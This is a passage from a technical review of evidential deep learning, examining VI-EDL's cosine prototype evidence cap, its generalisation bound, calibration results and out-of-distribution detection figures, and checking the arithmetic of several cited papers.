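Replacing Softplus with an exponential removes the shortage of evidence, but it makes the cap meaningless. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, built this version on CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Each class prototype in CLIP is the encoded form of a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog", and the model scores an image by its cosine to each sentence. Lu and colleagues turn the cosine directly into a Dirichlet parameter:

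α_k = exp((cos_k + 1) / τ)

The temperature τ is a constant 0.07. Since the cosine lies between −1 and 1, α_k lies between 1 and exp(2/0.07), or about 2.6 trillion.

The bound holds but guarantees almost nothing. An image whose cosine with a class's sentence is 0 still gets an alpha of about 1.6 million for that class. With ten classes, an image that had a cosine of 0 with every sentence would have a total alpha of about 16 million and a u below one in a million, even though it matches none of the classes. Totals this large can't reasonably be interpreted as counts of observations.

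When τ equals CLIP's own temperature, the mapping's expected probabilities are exactly CLIP's softmax probabilities, so Lu and colleagues can describe the existing model in Dirichlet terms without changing its predictions. They compare the Dirichlet distributions for an image before and after an attacker alters it, which does not require the totals to be realistic.

The totals depend on an arbitrary choice of temperature, and so does u, their measure of epistemic uncertainty. CLIP's learned temperature can fall to about 0.01, where u is practically zero for every image, so they calculate it at 0.07 instead. This change can alter how images rank by u, although they argue that it affects only the size of the values. Suppose that, with two classes, one image has cosines of 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.47 and 0.47. At a temperature of 0.07, the second image has the larger total, because two good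 matches outweigh one slightly better match. At 0.01, the small advantage of 0.5 over 0.47 matters more, and the first image's total is about ten times as large as the second's.

### Total evidence and the spread of the prototypes

The cap applies to each class separately, so without other restrictions all ten classes could reach 12 units together, for a total of 120 and a u of 0.08. The angles between the prototypes determine whether this can happen. If all ten pointed the same way, one feature vector could match them all.

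Evenly spread prototypes rule this out. Suppose every prototype has length 1 and the prototypes sum to zero, like the vectors from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. Then the cosines between any feature vector and the K prototypes also sum to zero. If the cosine to one class is 1, the others must sum to −1, and an even spread makes each of them −1/(K − 1). With ten classes this is about −0.11, well below the margin of 0.4.

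The total evidence can then hardly exceed the cap for a single class. A perfect match with one class gives the maximum, about 12 units. A feature vector midway between two of the ten prototypes has a cosine of 0.67 to each and a total of 10.7 units. One midway between three has a cosine of 0.51 to each and a total of 6.9. Therefore u cannot fall below about 10/(10 + 12), or 0.45.

This result holds only if the margin m is large enough. With m at 0 and γ still at 20, a perfect match gets about 21 units of evidence in total, while a feature vector midway between five classes gets 33. The image that fits five classes equally badly would then have a lower u (0.23) than the perfect match (0.32).

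Sharma and Mourya (2026) explain in *Beyond the Simplex* that K prototypes can all be equally far apart only if the feature vector has at least K − 1 entries. The 512 entries of ResNet-18 therefore allow up to 513 classes. VI-EDL learns its prototypes and does not force them to spread out. The fit term discourages two classes from sharing a direction, since the network could not then tell them apart, but does not guarantee that they won't.

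The network may also be unable to reach the cap, even though the cap is exact for the formula. A standard ResNet-18 replaces negative values with zero and then averages, so its feature vectors have no negative entries, and no two of them can be more than 90 degrees apart. Evenly spread prototypes are all slightly more than 90 degrees apart, so at most one of them can point in the same direction as a possible feature vector. The cosine for every other class must stay below 1.

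### Acceptance regions that close and cones that do not

Sharma and Mourya proved a stronger kind of limit for a different score, used in open-set recognition, where a classifier must reject inputs from classes that were not in its training set. Their score is the distance from the feature vector to the nearest prototype, divided by the average distance to the other prototypes. The classifier accepts an input if this ratio is at or below a threshold.

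For any set of distinct prototypes and any threshold below 1, they show that the accepted feature vectors form a compact region, meaning one that is closed and bounded. With prototypes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), for example, a feature vector's score is its distance to the nearer prototype divided by its distance to the farther one. The score is 0 at (1, 0), 2/4 = 0.5 at (3, 0), and 18/20 = 0.9 at (19, 0). Far enough out, the score exceeds any threshold below 1 and the classifier rejects the input.

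The theorem does not apply to a cosine prototype layer. The cosine to (1, 0) is 1 at all three points. The feature vectors that get at least a given amount of evidence from a prototype form an unbounded cone with its tip at the origin. If every feature vector is rescaled to the same length, the cones become caps on the surface of a sphere. These caps are compact only because the sphere is, so the result no longer gives any guarantee about inputs with extreme features.

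A second theorem from the same paper is more useful here. It limits how often the classifier accepts unknown inputs if their directions are scattered evenly over the sphere. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be close to a right angle from any given prototype. The same reasoning applies to cosine evidence. The chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least m to any of K prototypes, in d dimensions, is at most

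K × exp(−(d − 1) × m² / 2)

For ten classes, 512 dimensions and a margin of 0.4, this probability is less than one in 10,000 trillion. Sharma and Mourya also simulated their own score with four classes and 5,000 random directions. The classifier accepted 10.5% of the directions in three dimensions, 0.9% in five and none in eight or more.

This is the best formal argument for expecting unfamiliar inputs to get little evidence, but it assumes that their feature vectors point in random directions. A trained network does not produce random directions. ResNet-18's feature vectors all lie in the small part of the space that has no negative entries, and the network processes unfamiliar images with the same steps it learned for distinguishing its own classes. Sharma and Mourya add a term to their bound to allow for uneven directions. They warn that this term can be large when unknown inputs cluster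 along a few learned directions, and they recommend using the bound to compare dimensions rather than to predict actual error rates.

### VI-EDL's generalisation theorem

Tang and colleagues offer a guarantee of another kind, a generalisation bound. Such a bound limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. Theirs has the form

loss on new data ≤ training loss + complexity term + sampling term

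and holds with a probability that the user chooses. Besides limiting the loss, it is meant to settle an old question about EDL, namely why the formula α_k = e_k + 1 adds 1 and not some other number. The theorem replaces the 1 with a general prior weight λ_k. The complexity term grows with the sum of these weights, so Tang and colleagues conclude that the smallest permitted weights, all equal to 1, are "the theoretically optimal choice".

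The paper requires every prior weight λ_k to be at least 1, so any quantity that rises with λ is smallest when the weights equal 1. If the printed formula also held below 1, a weight of 0.5 would look even better, because with ten classes and β = 0.1 the factor that contains λ would fall from 23.4 to 12.2. Tang and colleagues impose the limit to avoid prior densities that become infinite at the edges, but Dirichlet distributions with weights between 0 and 1 are valid. Lu and colleagues give practical reasons for keeping alphas at 1 or above. Below 1, draws from the distribution concentrate on a few classes even when evidence is weak, and some uncertainty formulas become unstable near zero. These reasons support the limit as a design choice, but they do not show that 1 gives the lowest loss. Re-EDL, one of the methods that Tang and colleagues compare with theirs, treats the prior weight as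 a setting to tune.

The proof also has a problem in the step that produces the dependence on λ. Tang and colleagues assume that u never falls below some minimum u_min, which limits the total evidence to

M = (λ_1 + … + λ_K) × (1/u_min − 1)

The proof divides the network's output by M and later multiplies by M again, so M should cancel. The final formula keeps it. When M is at least 1, the extra factor only loosens the bound, so the inequality can still hold, but the conclusion about λ does not. Without M, the complexity term would be slightly smaller with a larger prior weight, because the remaining factor that depends on λ falls from 2.34 when every weight is 1 to 2.28 when every weight is 2, again for ten classes and β = 0.1.

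Even if the proof were flawless, the setting with the lowest upper bound might not have the lowest true loss. For example, one setting could have a true loss of 0.3 and a bound of 25, while another has a true loss of 0.4 and a bound of 22. An upper bound identifies the best setting only if it follows the true loss closely, and this one is probably very loose. Take CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, pixel values between 0 and 1, total evidence of at most 12 and β = 0.1. Even if all the network's weight matrices have a norm of just 1 and the unstated constant is also 1, the complexity term is about 22, several times the largest loss such a model could incur. Changing λ also changes the training loss and the definition of the loss itself, and the argument about the complexity term leaves out both effects.

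The proof assumes that the network ends in an ordinary linear layer rather than a cosine prototype layer. The cosine prototype layer could have justified the assumption about u_min. If no class can get more than E units of evidence, total evidence across K classes is at most K × E, so u is at least 1/(1 + E). But for the theorem to apply, E would have to be fixed before training, and VI-EDL learns it from the data. Like most generalisation bounds, the theorem also covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training set, so it guarantees nothing about unfamiliar inputs.

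### An unfamiliar input that points towards a prototype

For unfamiliar inputs, the cap guarantees only a maximum confidence. With ten classes and a cap of 12, no image, familiar or unfamiliar, can get a confidence above 0.59, so separating the two kinds depends on the cosines. If an unfamiliar image has a cosine of 0.95 to the heron prototype, it gets 11 units of evidence for heron, while a real heron with a cosine of 0.9 gets 10. Lowering the cap would reduce both numbers without reversing their order.

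Attackers can create such inputs deliberately. Lu and colleagues tested CLIP, which already ignores vector length, on images with each colour value changed by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, usually too little for a person to notice. One standard attack reduced its average accuracy over 16 datasets from 64.5% to 4.1%. On most of the datasets, CLIP's uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the classes, also fell. The altered images had moved away from the correct sentence and, at least relative to the alternatives, fitted a wrong one better than the originals had fitted the right one. Tang and colleagues tested VI-EDL with random noise but not with deliberate changes like these, and its evidence formula gives the same result for a given cosine whether an attacker or a real heron produced it.

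## Are the resulting probabilities and evidence totals calibrated?

VI-EDL outputs class probabilities and an evidence total for each input. The probabilities should match how often the classifier is right, which is the usual meaning of calibration. The evidence total should reflect how much the model has learned about similar inputs, because EDL treats evidence as a count of observations. The probabilities can be accurate even if the total is meaningless as a count, so the two need separate tests.

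### The confidence that VI-EDL's loss favours

Tang and colleagues report accuracy, detection scores and average uncertainty, but no calibration error. The loss gives a rough idea of how confident the model will be, because the amount of evidence that minimises the loss depends on the penalty weight β. The table shows the resulting confidence for an unmistakable image from one of ten classes.

| β | Evidence that minimises the loss | Confidence | u |
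|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 0.03 | 18 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.97 |

The paper describes its settings in two ways, and the values of β in the table cover both. With VI-EDL's accuracy of 92.3% on CIFAR-10, a network that never exceeded the confidence in the table would have an ECE of at least 0.11 with the smallest β and at least 0.79 with the largest. A real network will not reach the minimum exactly for every image, so the true error would have to be measured. But raising the evidence cap would not remove this underconfidence, because the penalty already pushes the evidence below what accurate probabilities need.

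Tang and colleagues' test on driving scenes also suggests that the probabilities may be too low. The average u on normal scenes was 0.41. Even when the leading class has all the evidence, its probability is only 1 − u × (1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes. An average u of 0.41 therefore limits average confidence to 0.63 with ten classes and 0.79 with two. They don't report accuracy for this test, but a ten-class model that was right on more than 63% of normal scenes would be underconfident.

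Limiting evidence lowers confidence in right and wrong predictions alike, so it can remove overconfidence and still make calibration worse overall. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of 80 clear images and 50% of 20 blurred ones, and gives 0.99 confidence to all of them. Its ECE is 0.106, almost entirely because of the blurred images. If a limit on evidence reduces confidence to 0.50 for the blurred images and 0.60 for the clear ones, the blurred images become perfectly calibrated, but confidence in the clear ones is now 0.38 too low, and the ECE rises to 0.304.

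### Calibration error of prototype predictions

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of VI-EDL's five authors, measured the calibration of cosine-based predictions directly. It tracked the ECE of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, during training on CIFAR-10. The error reached its minimum at about epoch 60 and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

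They also made predictions from class prototypes, which were weighted averages of the training images' feature vectors rather than learned vectors as in VI-EDL. Before averaging, they scaled each feature vector to length 1, and they gave more weight to images if the network assigned their true class a high probability. A softmax over the cosines between an image's feature vector and the prototypes produced the class probabilities.

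Under ordinary training, the ECE of these prototype predictions, like that of the trained classifier, reached its minimum at epoch 60 and then rose. The cosine ignores vector length, so longer feature vectors cannot explain the increase. The angles are a more likely cause. By epoch 200 the feature vectors formed compact clusters, and the low-confidence ones near the cluster boundaries had almost disappeared. A misclassified image may then lie well inside the wrong cluster and have a high cosine with that cluster's prototype. The result comes from one network and one dataset, but it shows that removing vector length does not by itself prevent overconfidence.

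To remedy this, Xie and colleagues save the network at its best-calibrated epoch and train again, using the saved network's ordinary class probabilities and prototype predictions as additional targets. With both targets, the ECE of the prototype predictions kept falling throughout training. The table shows the ECE, in per cent, of the final classifier, which has an ordinary linear output layer.

| Additional targets | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
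|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.36 | 9.19 | 5.54 |
| Early class probabilities | 0.75 | 3.30 | 2.50 |
| Early prototype predictions | 0.83 | 2.23 | 6.62 |
| Both, from the early network | 0.54 | 1.28 | 1.38 |
| Both, from a late network | 2.14 | 6.24 | 3.63 |

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, prototype predictions alone reduced the error on two datasets and increased it on the third. With the same cosine formula, the error was much higher when both targets came from a late network than with an early one, so the quality of the prototype predictions depended on the features used to compute them.

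### Temperature scaling and logit normalisation

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct confidence after training. A developer divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax, and chooses the temperature that best fits held-out examples. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the predicted class stays the same.

In a cosine softmax, dividing the scores by a temperature T changes the scale from s to s/T. A comparison of cosine and linear layers before temperature scaling therefore partly reflects the choice of s. A comparison after temperature scaling is a clearer test of whether cosines separate right from wrong predictions better than linear scores do.

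VI-EDL has no softmax, but a developer could adjust its confidence by multiplying all its evidence by a constant. Suppose a ten-class model assigns an image 10 units of evidence, all for one class. Its confidence is 11/20, or 0.55. Multiplying the evidence by 20 raises this to 201/210, or 0.96. Every input's total evidence grows by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs by u does not change. Unlike a change to the scale γ, this correction could therefore fix average confidence without affecting how well u detects unfamiliar inputs.

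The constant would also turn 10 supposed observations into 200, although the model had learned nothing more. Its value depends on the classifier's accuracy, so matching confidence to accuracy cannot show that the evidence is a valid count. Its reliability also depends on the examples used to choose it, and Xie and colleagues note that corrections made after training perform poorly when the data change.

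Logit normalisation, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, acts during training instead. It divides the list of class scores by the list's length and by a fixed temperature τ:

normalised scores = z / (τ × ‖z‖)

With logit normalisation, scores of (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) give the same result, so the network can no longer lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by the same factor. Logit normalisation acts on the finished scores, so the relative lengths of the class weight vectors still affect the result, unlike in a cosine layer.

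The temperature τ matters here just as the cap does in VI-EDL. With ten classes, the highest probability the normalised scores can produce is 0.24 when τ is 1 and 0.9998 when τ is 0.1. Normalisation removes one cause of overconfidence, but depending on τ, the network may still be overconfident or may be unable to assign a high probability when one is justified.

Xie and colleagues' comparison includes two related methods, MbLS and BalCAL. MbLS limits the gaps between a network's class scores. BalCAL combines a linear classifier with a second one whose class vectors are fixed and evenly spread, like the ideal prototypes in the discussion of the bound. BalCAL reduced ECE from 3.36% to 2.46% on CIFAR-10, from 9.19% to 4.03% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.54% to 1.48% on Tiny-ImageNet. MbLS did about as well as BalCAL on Tiny-ImageNet but barely changed the error on the other two datasets. Fixed class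 directions may therefore help, but BalCAL also combines two classifiers, which could explain some or all of its improvement.

### Calibration error in evidential models

Xie and colleagues also tested standard EDL on Llama3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions. They measured ECE and a variant called adaptive ECE, which gives every bin the same number of predictions. All figures are percentages.

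| Dataset | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, EDL | Adaptive ECE, ordinary training | Adaptive ECE, EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 17.24 | 11.25 | 17.12 | 13.25 |
| ARC-Easy | 6.54 | 2.60 | 6.48 | 5.75 |
| SciQ | 6.42 | 2.86 | 6.10 | 6.22 |

EDL more than halves ordinary ECE on SciQ but does not improve adaptive ECE. This is probably because most of EDL's confidences fall into a few of the equal-width bins used by ordinary ECE, where overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out. Adaptive ECE splits these crowded bins and reveals the errors.

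IB-EDL, a variant that suppresses excessive evidence, shows the same pattern. Its ECE on ARC-Challenge was 3.98%, far below EDL's, but its adaptive ECE was 9.98%. VI-EDL also restrains evidence, so a low ECE in any future test of it might only mean that confidence is right on average within each bin.

A model that is well calibrated on familiar data may also be poorly calibrated on new data. After fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, the EDL model had an ECE of 18.40% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The model with ordinary training did worse, at 25.42%.

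Lu and colleagues convert CLIP's cosine scores into a Dirichlet distribution. They fine-tuned CLIP so that its distributions for attacked images stayed close to those for the originals. Under a strong attack, the resulting model had a lower ECE, averaged over 16 datasets, than models fine-tuned with rival methods. This comparison shows the benefit of the whole procedure but not how much the Dirichlet conversion contributed, and their test of the loss's individual parts reports only accuracy.

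Converting cosines to probabilities works like temperature scaling. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 to two classes. The leading class gets a probability of 0.99 at a temperature of 0.01, which is close to CLIP's, but 0.67 at the 0.07 that Lu and colleagues use. They chose 0.07 because it is a common setting in this type of training, rather than to make confidence match accuracy on held-out examples.

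### Total evidence and the amount of training data

If evidence is a count of observations, a model trained on more herons should have more evidence for a typical heron. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) shows why evidential deep learning (EDL) training does not produce this result.

Their clearest case is a loss that averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution and adds λ times a KL penalty on all the classes. For one image with one label, the loss is lowest when the network adds 1/λ to the alpha of the labelled class and leaves the other alphas at 1. If similar images have different labels, the best output divides the 1/λ units among the classes in proportion to how often each label occurs:

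target α_k = 1 + (1/λ) × true probability of class k

The true probabilities add up to one, so the alphas add up to K + 1/λ, and

u = K / (K + 1/λ)

With ten classes and a λ of 0.1, u is 0.5. The formula does not include the number of training images, so more data help the network estimate the class probabilities, but the total evidence it should output stays at 10 units. Ambiguity doesn't change the total either. An image that is certainly a heron has a target alpha of 11 for heron, and one that is equally likely to be a heron or a stork has 6 for each, but u is 0.5 for both images.

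Shen and colleagues tested this prediction by training EDL models on training sets of different sizes. They measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the lists of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution differed. As the training sets grew, accuracy on held-out data rose, but average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

The models' estimates of noise in the data also changed with λ, a training setting unrelated to the data, because the formula for the target probabilities includes λ. For an unmistakable image from one of ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 0.55 when λ is 0.1, 0.92 when it is 0.01 and 0.99 when it is 0.001.

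The argument concerns the loss and makes no assumption about the output layer, so it applies to cosine prototype layers as well as linear ones. Shen and colleagues' theorem also covers the squared error that VI-EDL uses instead of cross-entropy, although the target no longer has a simple formula. The table of β values above gives the approximate target for an unmistakable image. With β at 0.1, the network should output about 5 units of evidence whether it trained on 500 images or 50,000.

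The criticism fits VI-EDL better than the original EDL. Shen and colleagues write the original loss with a penalty on every class, but the actual penalty excludes the true class, so the evidence for an unambiguous image can grow without limit. In VI-EDL, β sets a fixed target for that evidence.

The cap does not restore the link between evidence and the amount of training data. If the cap is above the target, it does not affect the target. If it is below, the network should output as much evidence as the cap allows, which is also the same for any number of training images. More training data could still raise the evidence for new images indirectly, by moving their feature vectors closer to the right prototypes. Shen and colleagues' experiments concentrated on methods based on cross-entropy, so it is still a prediction that VI-EDL's uncertainty stays nearly constant as the training set grows.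 A developer could test this by training VI-EDL on 1%, 10% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and comparing the average u on the test images.

### Different totals for the same prediction

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, describe what a correct Dirichlet distribution would look like. They imagine collecting a new training set of the same size many times and training an ordinary classifier on each one. The classifiers' predictions for a given input would differ, and their spread, which they call the reference distribution, shows how uncertain the prediction is because the data are limited. This spread should narrow with more data.

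They then examine whether EDL losses could lead a network to it. Some losses depend only on the expected class probabilities, so the alphas (2, 1, 1) and (200, 100, 100) are equally good because both give probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. But u is 0.75 for the first set and less than 0.01 for the second. The network cannot learn from the labels which total is right, so the total is not statistically identifiable.

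Other losses, including the squared error in EDL and VI-EDL, average the error over all the class probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution could produce. Without a penalty, such a loss is lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point. The model would then have no epistemic uncertainty, however few images it was trained on.

A KL penalty prevents the collapse, but Jürgens and colleagues show that it does so by imposing an "uncertainty budget", in which the penalty weight sets the total uncertainty the network must express over the training set. This budget is not derived from the reference distribution, so the two match only by chance.

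Their theorem proves only that, for any source of data, there is some penalty weight and some input for which the learned distribution is wrong. A well-chosen weight might still work reasonably well, and the evidence against this comes from their experiments.

In one test, each input was a single number between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and then fell back. The test used 100 training sets to estimate the reference distribution and was repeated with 100, 500 and 1,000 examples per set. The evidential models' intervals differed substantially from the reference at every size. None of the six penalty weights tried, from 0 to 0.5, brought the distributions close together. The problem was small and artificial, but the correct answer was available for comparison.

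A cosine prototype layer narrows the range of possible evidence totals. With three classes and a cap of 12 units per class, no alpha can exceed 13. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 can then come from any alphas in that ratio between (2, 1, 1) and (13, 6.5, 6.5), if the prototypes are close enough together for one feature vector to match all three. Across that range, u still varies from 0.75 to 0.12. Once training has fixed γ and m, the cap also prevents the distribution from collapsing to a point, but it limits how narrow the distribution can become even when a very large training set would justify near-certainty.

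### EDL as approximate Bayesian inference

Training in both VI-EDL and standard EDL amounts to variational inference, which is one defence of their evidence totals. If a network approximates a Bayesian posterior, its evidence might seem to be a proper count.

The difficulty is that, in Carlotti and colleagues' account, this posterior comes from a model in which each image has its own hidden list of class probabilities and contributes one label. Under the model's assumptions, other images' labels give no information about that list, so the exact posterior for a training image is the flat prior plus one observation. With ten classes, the total alpha is 11 and u is 0.91, whether the training set contains ten images or ten million. The penalty weight can make the label count as more than one observation, but the developer then chooses that count.

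The network shares information between images because the same weights process all of them. This helps it predict the labels of new images but does not change the total evidence that the loss favours. Carlotti and colleagues reach the same formula for u as Shen and colleagues, with a fixed total in place of one that grows with the data. The Bayesian derivation is correct, but it explains the failure that Shen and colleagues observed without resolving it.

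### Evidence as a count of nearby training images

Carlotti and colleagues propose to repair the count by estimating it separately. Their method, density-informed pseudo-counts, calculates the alphas as

α_k = 1 + n × density(x) × P(class k given x)

where n is the number of training images, and the density indicates how common inputs like x are in the training set. An ordinary classifier supplies the class probabilities. Suppose n times the density is 30 for a photograph, and the classifier gives 90% to heron and 10% to stork. Heron gets 27 units of evidence and stork gets 3, and with ten classes u is 10/40, or 0.25. With ten times as many training images, the total would be 300 and u would fall to 0.03. In a region without training images, the evidence would be close to zero.

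Carlotti and colleagues proved that the Dirichlet distribution narrows around the true class probabilities as the data grow, if the density and class probability estimates approach their true values. The distribution should narrow this way if its evidence counts observations, but the EDL loss alone does not achieve this.

They measured calibration with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.9 for an even split over ten classes. On CIFAR-10 their method scored 0.098. When they removed the factor n, accuracy stayed at 95.0% but the Brier score rose to 0.765, because the evidence was too small to outweigh the prior.

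Removing the density and keeping n slightly improved calibration on familiar images, with a Brier score of 0.083, but left the model unable to tell when an image was unfamiliar.

The method still contains an arbitrary choice of scale. A density must be multiplied by the volume of a neighbourhood to give a number of images, and the formula omits this volume. For CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues estimated the density from feature vectors with 640 entries. Halving every entry would multiply the density by 2⁶⁴⁰ without changing the images. They include a scale parameter for the density and report that their results are robust to imprecise density estimates. But to interpret the total as a number of similar images, a developer would have to specify how close an image must be to qualify as similar.

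Shen and colleagues suggest another way to get the evidence totals. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. That spread resembles Jürgens and colleagues' reference distribution. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the resulting uncertainty did fall as the training set grew. The drawback is having to train several networks.

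A cosine layer could supply the class probabilities while a density estimate or a group of networks determined the evidence total. The cap would then have to apply only to the cosine scores, or rise with the amount of data, because a count of similar images has no fixed maximum.

### Evidence as a ranking

EDL can be defended more modestly without claiming that evidence is a count. Jürgens and colleagues point out that many tasks need only relative uncertainty. For example, u can help pick out unfamiliar images as long as it tends to be higher for them than for familiar ones. If every evidence total were ten times too large, the images would still be ranked in the same order. Jürgens and colleagues think this is probably why EDL often performs well in such tasks even though its distributions are wrong.

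Shen and colleagues reach a similar view. They compare EDL to energy-based detectors, which learn a score that should be high for familiar inputs and low for others but is not meant to count anything. On CIFAR-10, they found that smaller values of λ gave better detection, down to the smallest they tried, 0.0001. By their formula, this value corresponds to 10,000 units of evidence for every familiar image. The total therefore ranked inputs best at a setting where it made no sense as a count of what the model had learned about each image.

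Hayta and colleagues show that a useful ranking does not require a loss that depends on total evidence. They replaced EDL's loss with simpler ones that use only the expected class probabilities, and tested the models on recordings of spoken commands. The models could decline to answer when they were uncertain. Their trade-off between the number of recordings answered and accuracy on those recordings was comparable to that of standard EDL. An ordinary softmax classifier's trade-off was also comparable.

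A developer who uses VI-EDL in this way can use held-out data to choose a threshold for u, such as one that accepts 95% of familiar images. The threshold might be 0.3 in one trained network and 0.8 in another, and neither value would measure the network's knowledge.

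## Does low evidence pick out unfamiliar inputs?

Tang and colleagues tested whether VI-EDL gives unfamiliar images less evidence than familiar ones. In the first experiment, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images were house numbers (SVHN), flowers, and photographs from CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. In the second, they trained on BloodMNIST, and the unfamiliar images showed colorectal tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs. They trained each network for at most 30 epochs and averaged the figures over five runs.

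The table shows CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for softmax, standard EDL, an ensemble of five softmax networks, NatPN (another network that outputs a full distribution), and three EDL variants. I-EDL reweights the training loss by how informative the evidence is, Re-EDL simplifies the loss, and F-EDL replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Flowers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, SVHN | FPR95, Flowers | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
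|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.85 | 83.82 | 80.94 | 72.71 | 79.31 | 78.01 | 87.27 |
| Ensemble of five | 91.12 | 87.32 | 84.14 | 84.27 | 53.86 | 70.90 | 60.01 |
| NatPN | 86.45 | 86.19 | 85.11 | 85.01 | 71.69 | 68.53 | 65.68 |
| EDL | 82.03 | 80.38 | 82.24 | 82.57 | 90.47 | 73.62 | 70.59 |
| I-EDL | 87.33 | 85.22 | 84.78 | 84.48 | 69.12 | 59.48 | 62.98 |
| Re-EDL | 90.10 | 90.92 | 86.52 | 87.40 | 57.70 | 66.68 | 57.74 |
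| F-EDL | 89.27 | 82.22 | 87.25 | 87.28 | 45.35 | 57.10 | 61.42 |
| VI-EDL | 92.32 | 93.62 | 87.86 | 87.55 | 19.11 | 56.12 | 65.61 |

VI-EDL has the best AUROC on all three sets, but its lead shrinks from 2.7 points on house numbers to 0.6 on flowers and 0.15 on CIFAR-100. Its FPR95 is far better than the other methods' on house numbers, but worse than four of them on CIFAR-100, where it scores 65.61% and Re-EDL scores 57.74%. VI-EDL has the best average FPR95 only because of house numbers. Without them, it averages 60.9% and F-EDL averages 59.3%.

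Tang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 91.33% for VI-EDL, but the three values in the table average 89.68%. Their average for Re-EDL is also too high: it should be 88.28%, not 89.61%. VI-EDL still ranks first after these corrections.

On the medical images, VI-EDL's advantage was much larger. Its average AUROC was 75.25%, against 64.84% for the next best method, and its average FPR95 was 37.40%, against 85.83%. Some of the other methods did worse than chance. Standard EDL, for example, had an AUROC of 15.33% on organ scans, so it usually assigned more evidence to an organ scan than to a blood cell.

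VI-EDL's results on kidney cells suggest that most kidney images get little evidence, but a sizeable minority get more than most real blood cells do. If FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold accepting 95% of familiar ones, 25.34% of the kidney images pass. The rest contribute at least 0.747 × 0.95, or 0.71, to the AUROC. Since the AUROC is only 0.7625, the images that pass can add at most 0.053, so on average they have a lower u than about 79% of the blood cells.

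### Noise, rain and fog

In another test, Tang and colleagues added random noise at three strengths to CIFAR-10 images and checked whether u separated the noisy images from the clean ones. VI-EDL's AUROC was 62.16% for the weakest noise, 81.52% for the middle strength and 98.59% for the strongest. F-EDL, the next best, reached 59.35%, 75.80% and 89.15%, while softmax never exceeded 56%.

The AUROC of 98.59% for the strongest noise is hard to reconcile with the FPR95 of 24.06% in the same table, and one of the two numbers may be wrong. With that FPR95, AUROC cannot exceed 98.80%, and it could reach 98.59% only if nearly all the noisy images that passed the threshold were just inside it.

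The test also leaves out how accurately each network classified the noisy images. A slightly grainy photo of a cat still shows a cat, so a high u is arguably a false alarm if the network classifies the photo correctly.

For a test on driving scenes, they took 1,000 clean images from the BDD100K dataset and added synthetic rain to 500 and synthetic fog to the other 500. They report only the average u for each method:

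| Average u | VI-EDL | F-EDL | Re-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scenes | 0.4126 | 0.2500 | 0.2333 |
| Rain and fog | 0.5806 | 0.3148 | 0.2631 |
| Difference | 0.1680 | 0.0648 | 0.0298 |

Tang and colleagues report VI-EDL's difference as 0.1380, but the two averages differ by 0.1680. They also use 0.1380 to calculate that this difference is 4.63 times Re-EDL's, so the mistake may be in one of the averages. For instance, an average of 0.5506 for rain and fog would give a difference of 0.1380.

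With either number, VI-EDL has the largest gap, but a gap between averages does not show how well a threshold on u would separate normal from altered scenes. Suppose u is 0.1 for half of the normal scenes and 0.7 for the rest, and 0.3 for half of the altered scenes and 0.9 for the rest. The averages differ by 0.2, which is more than the gap for VI-EDL, yet half of the normal scenes have a higher u than half of the altered ones. Evaluating the driver alarm that Tang and colleagues propose would require figures such as AUROC or FPR95 for this test.

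### The ablation and the weak baselines

Tang and colleagues tested what each part of VI-EDL contributes by removing the cosine prototype layer, the penalty on evidence for all classes, or both. Where they removed the cosine layer, they used a linear layer followed by Softplus instead. All values are percentages, and the last three columns are AUROC.

| Version | Accuracy | SVHN | Flowers | CIFAR-100 |
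|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 66.93 | 33.32 | 65.10 | 61.84 |
| Cosine layer only | 80.32 | 81.51 | 78.18 | 78.81 |
| Penalty only | 73.87 | 82.52 | 73.36 | 78.37 |
| Both | 92.32 | 93.62 | 87.86 | 87.55 |

Each part improves detection on its own, and the two together improve it more. With neither, the network assigns more evidence to most house numbers than to most familiar photographs, which is the failure the cosine layer is meant to prevent.

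But accuracy also rises by 25 points between the first row and the last. A network that can't reliably tell cats from trucks has poor feature vectors, which make unfamiliar images harder to detect under any output layer. The ablation therefore can't separate the effect of bounded evidence from the effect of a better-trained network. It also doesn't test the cosine layer with the original EDL penalty, so it doesn't show whether the penalty has to cover the true class.

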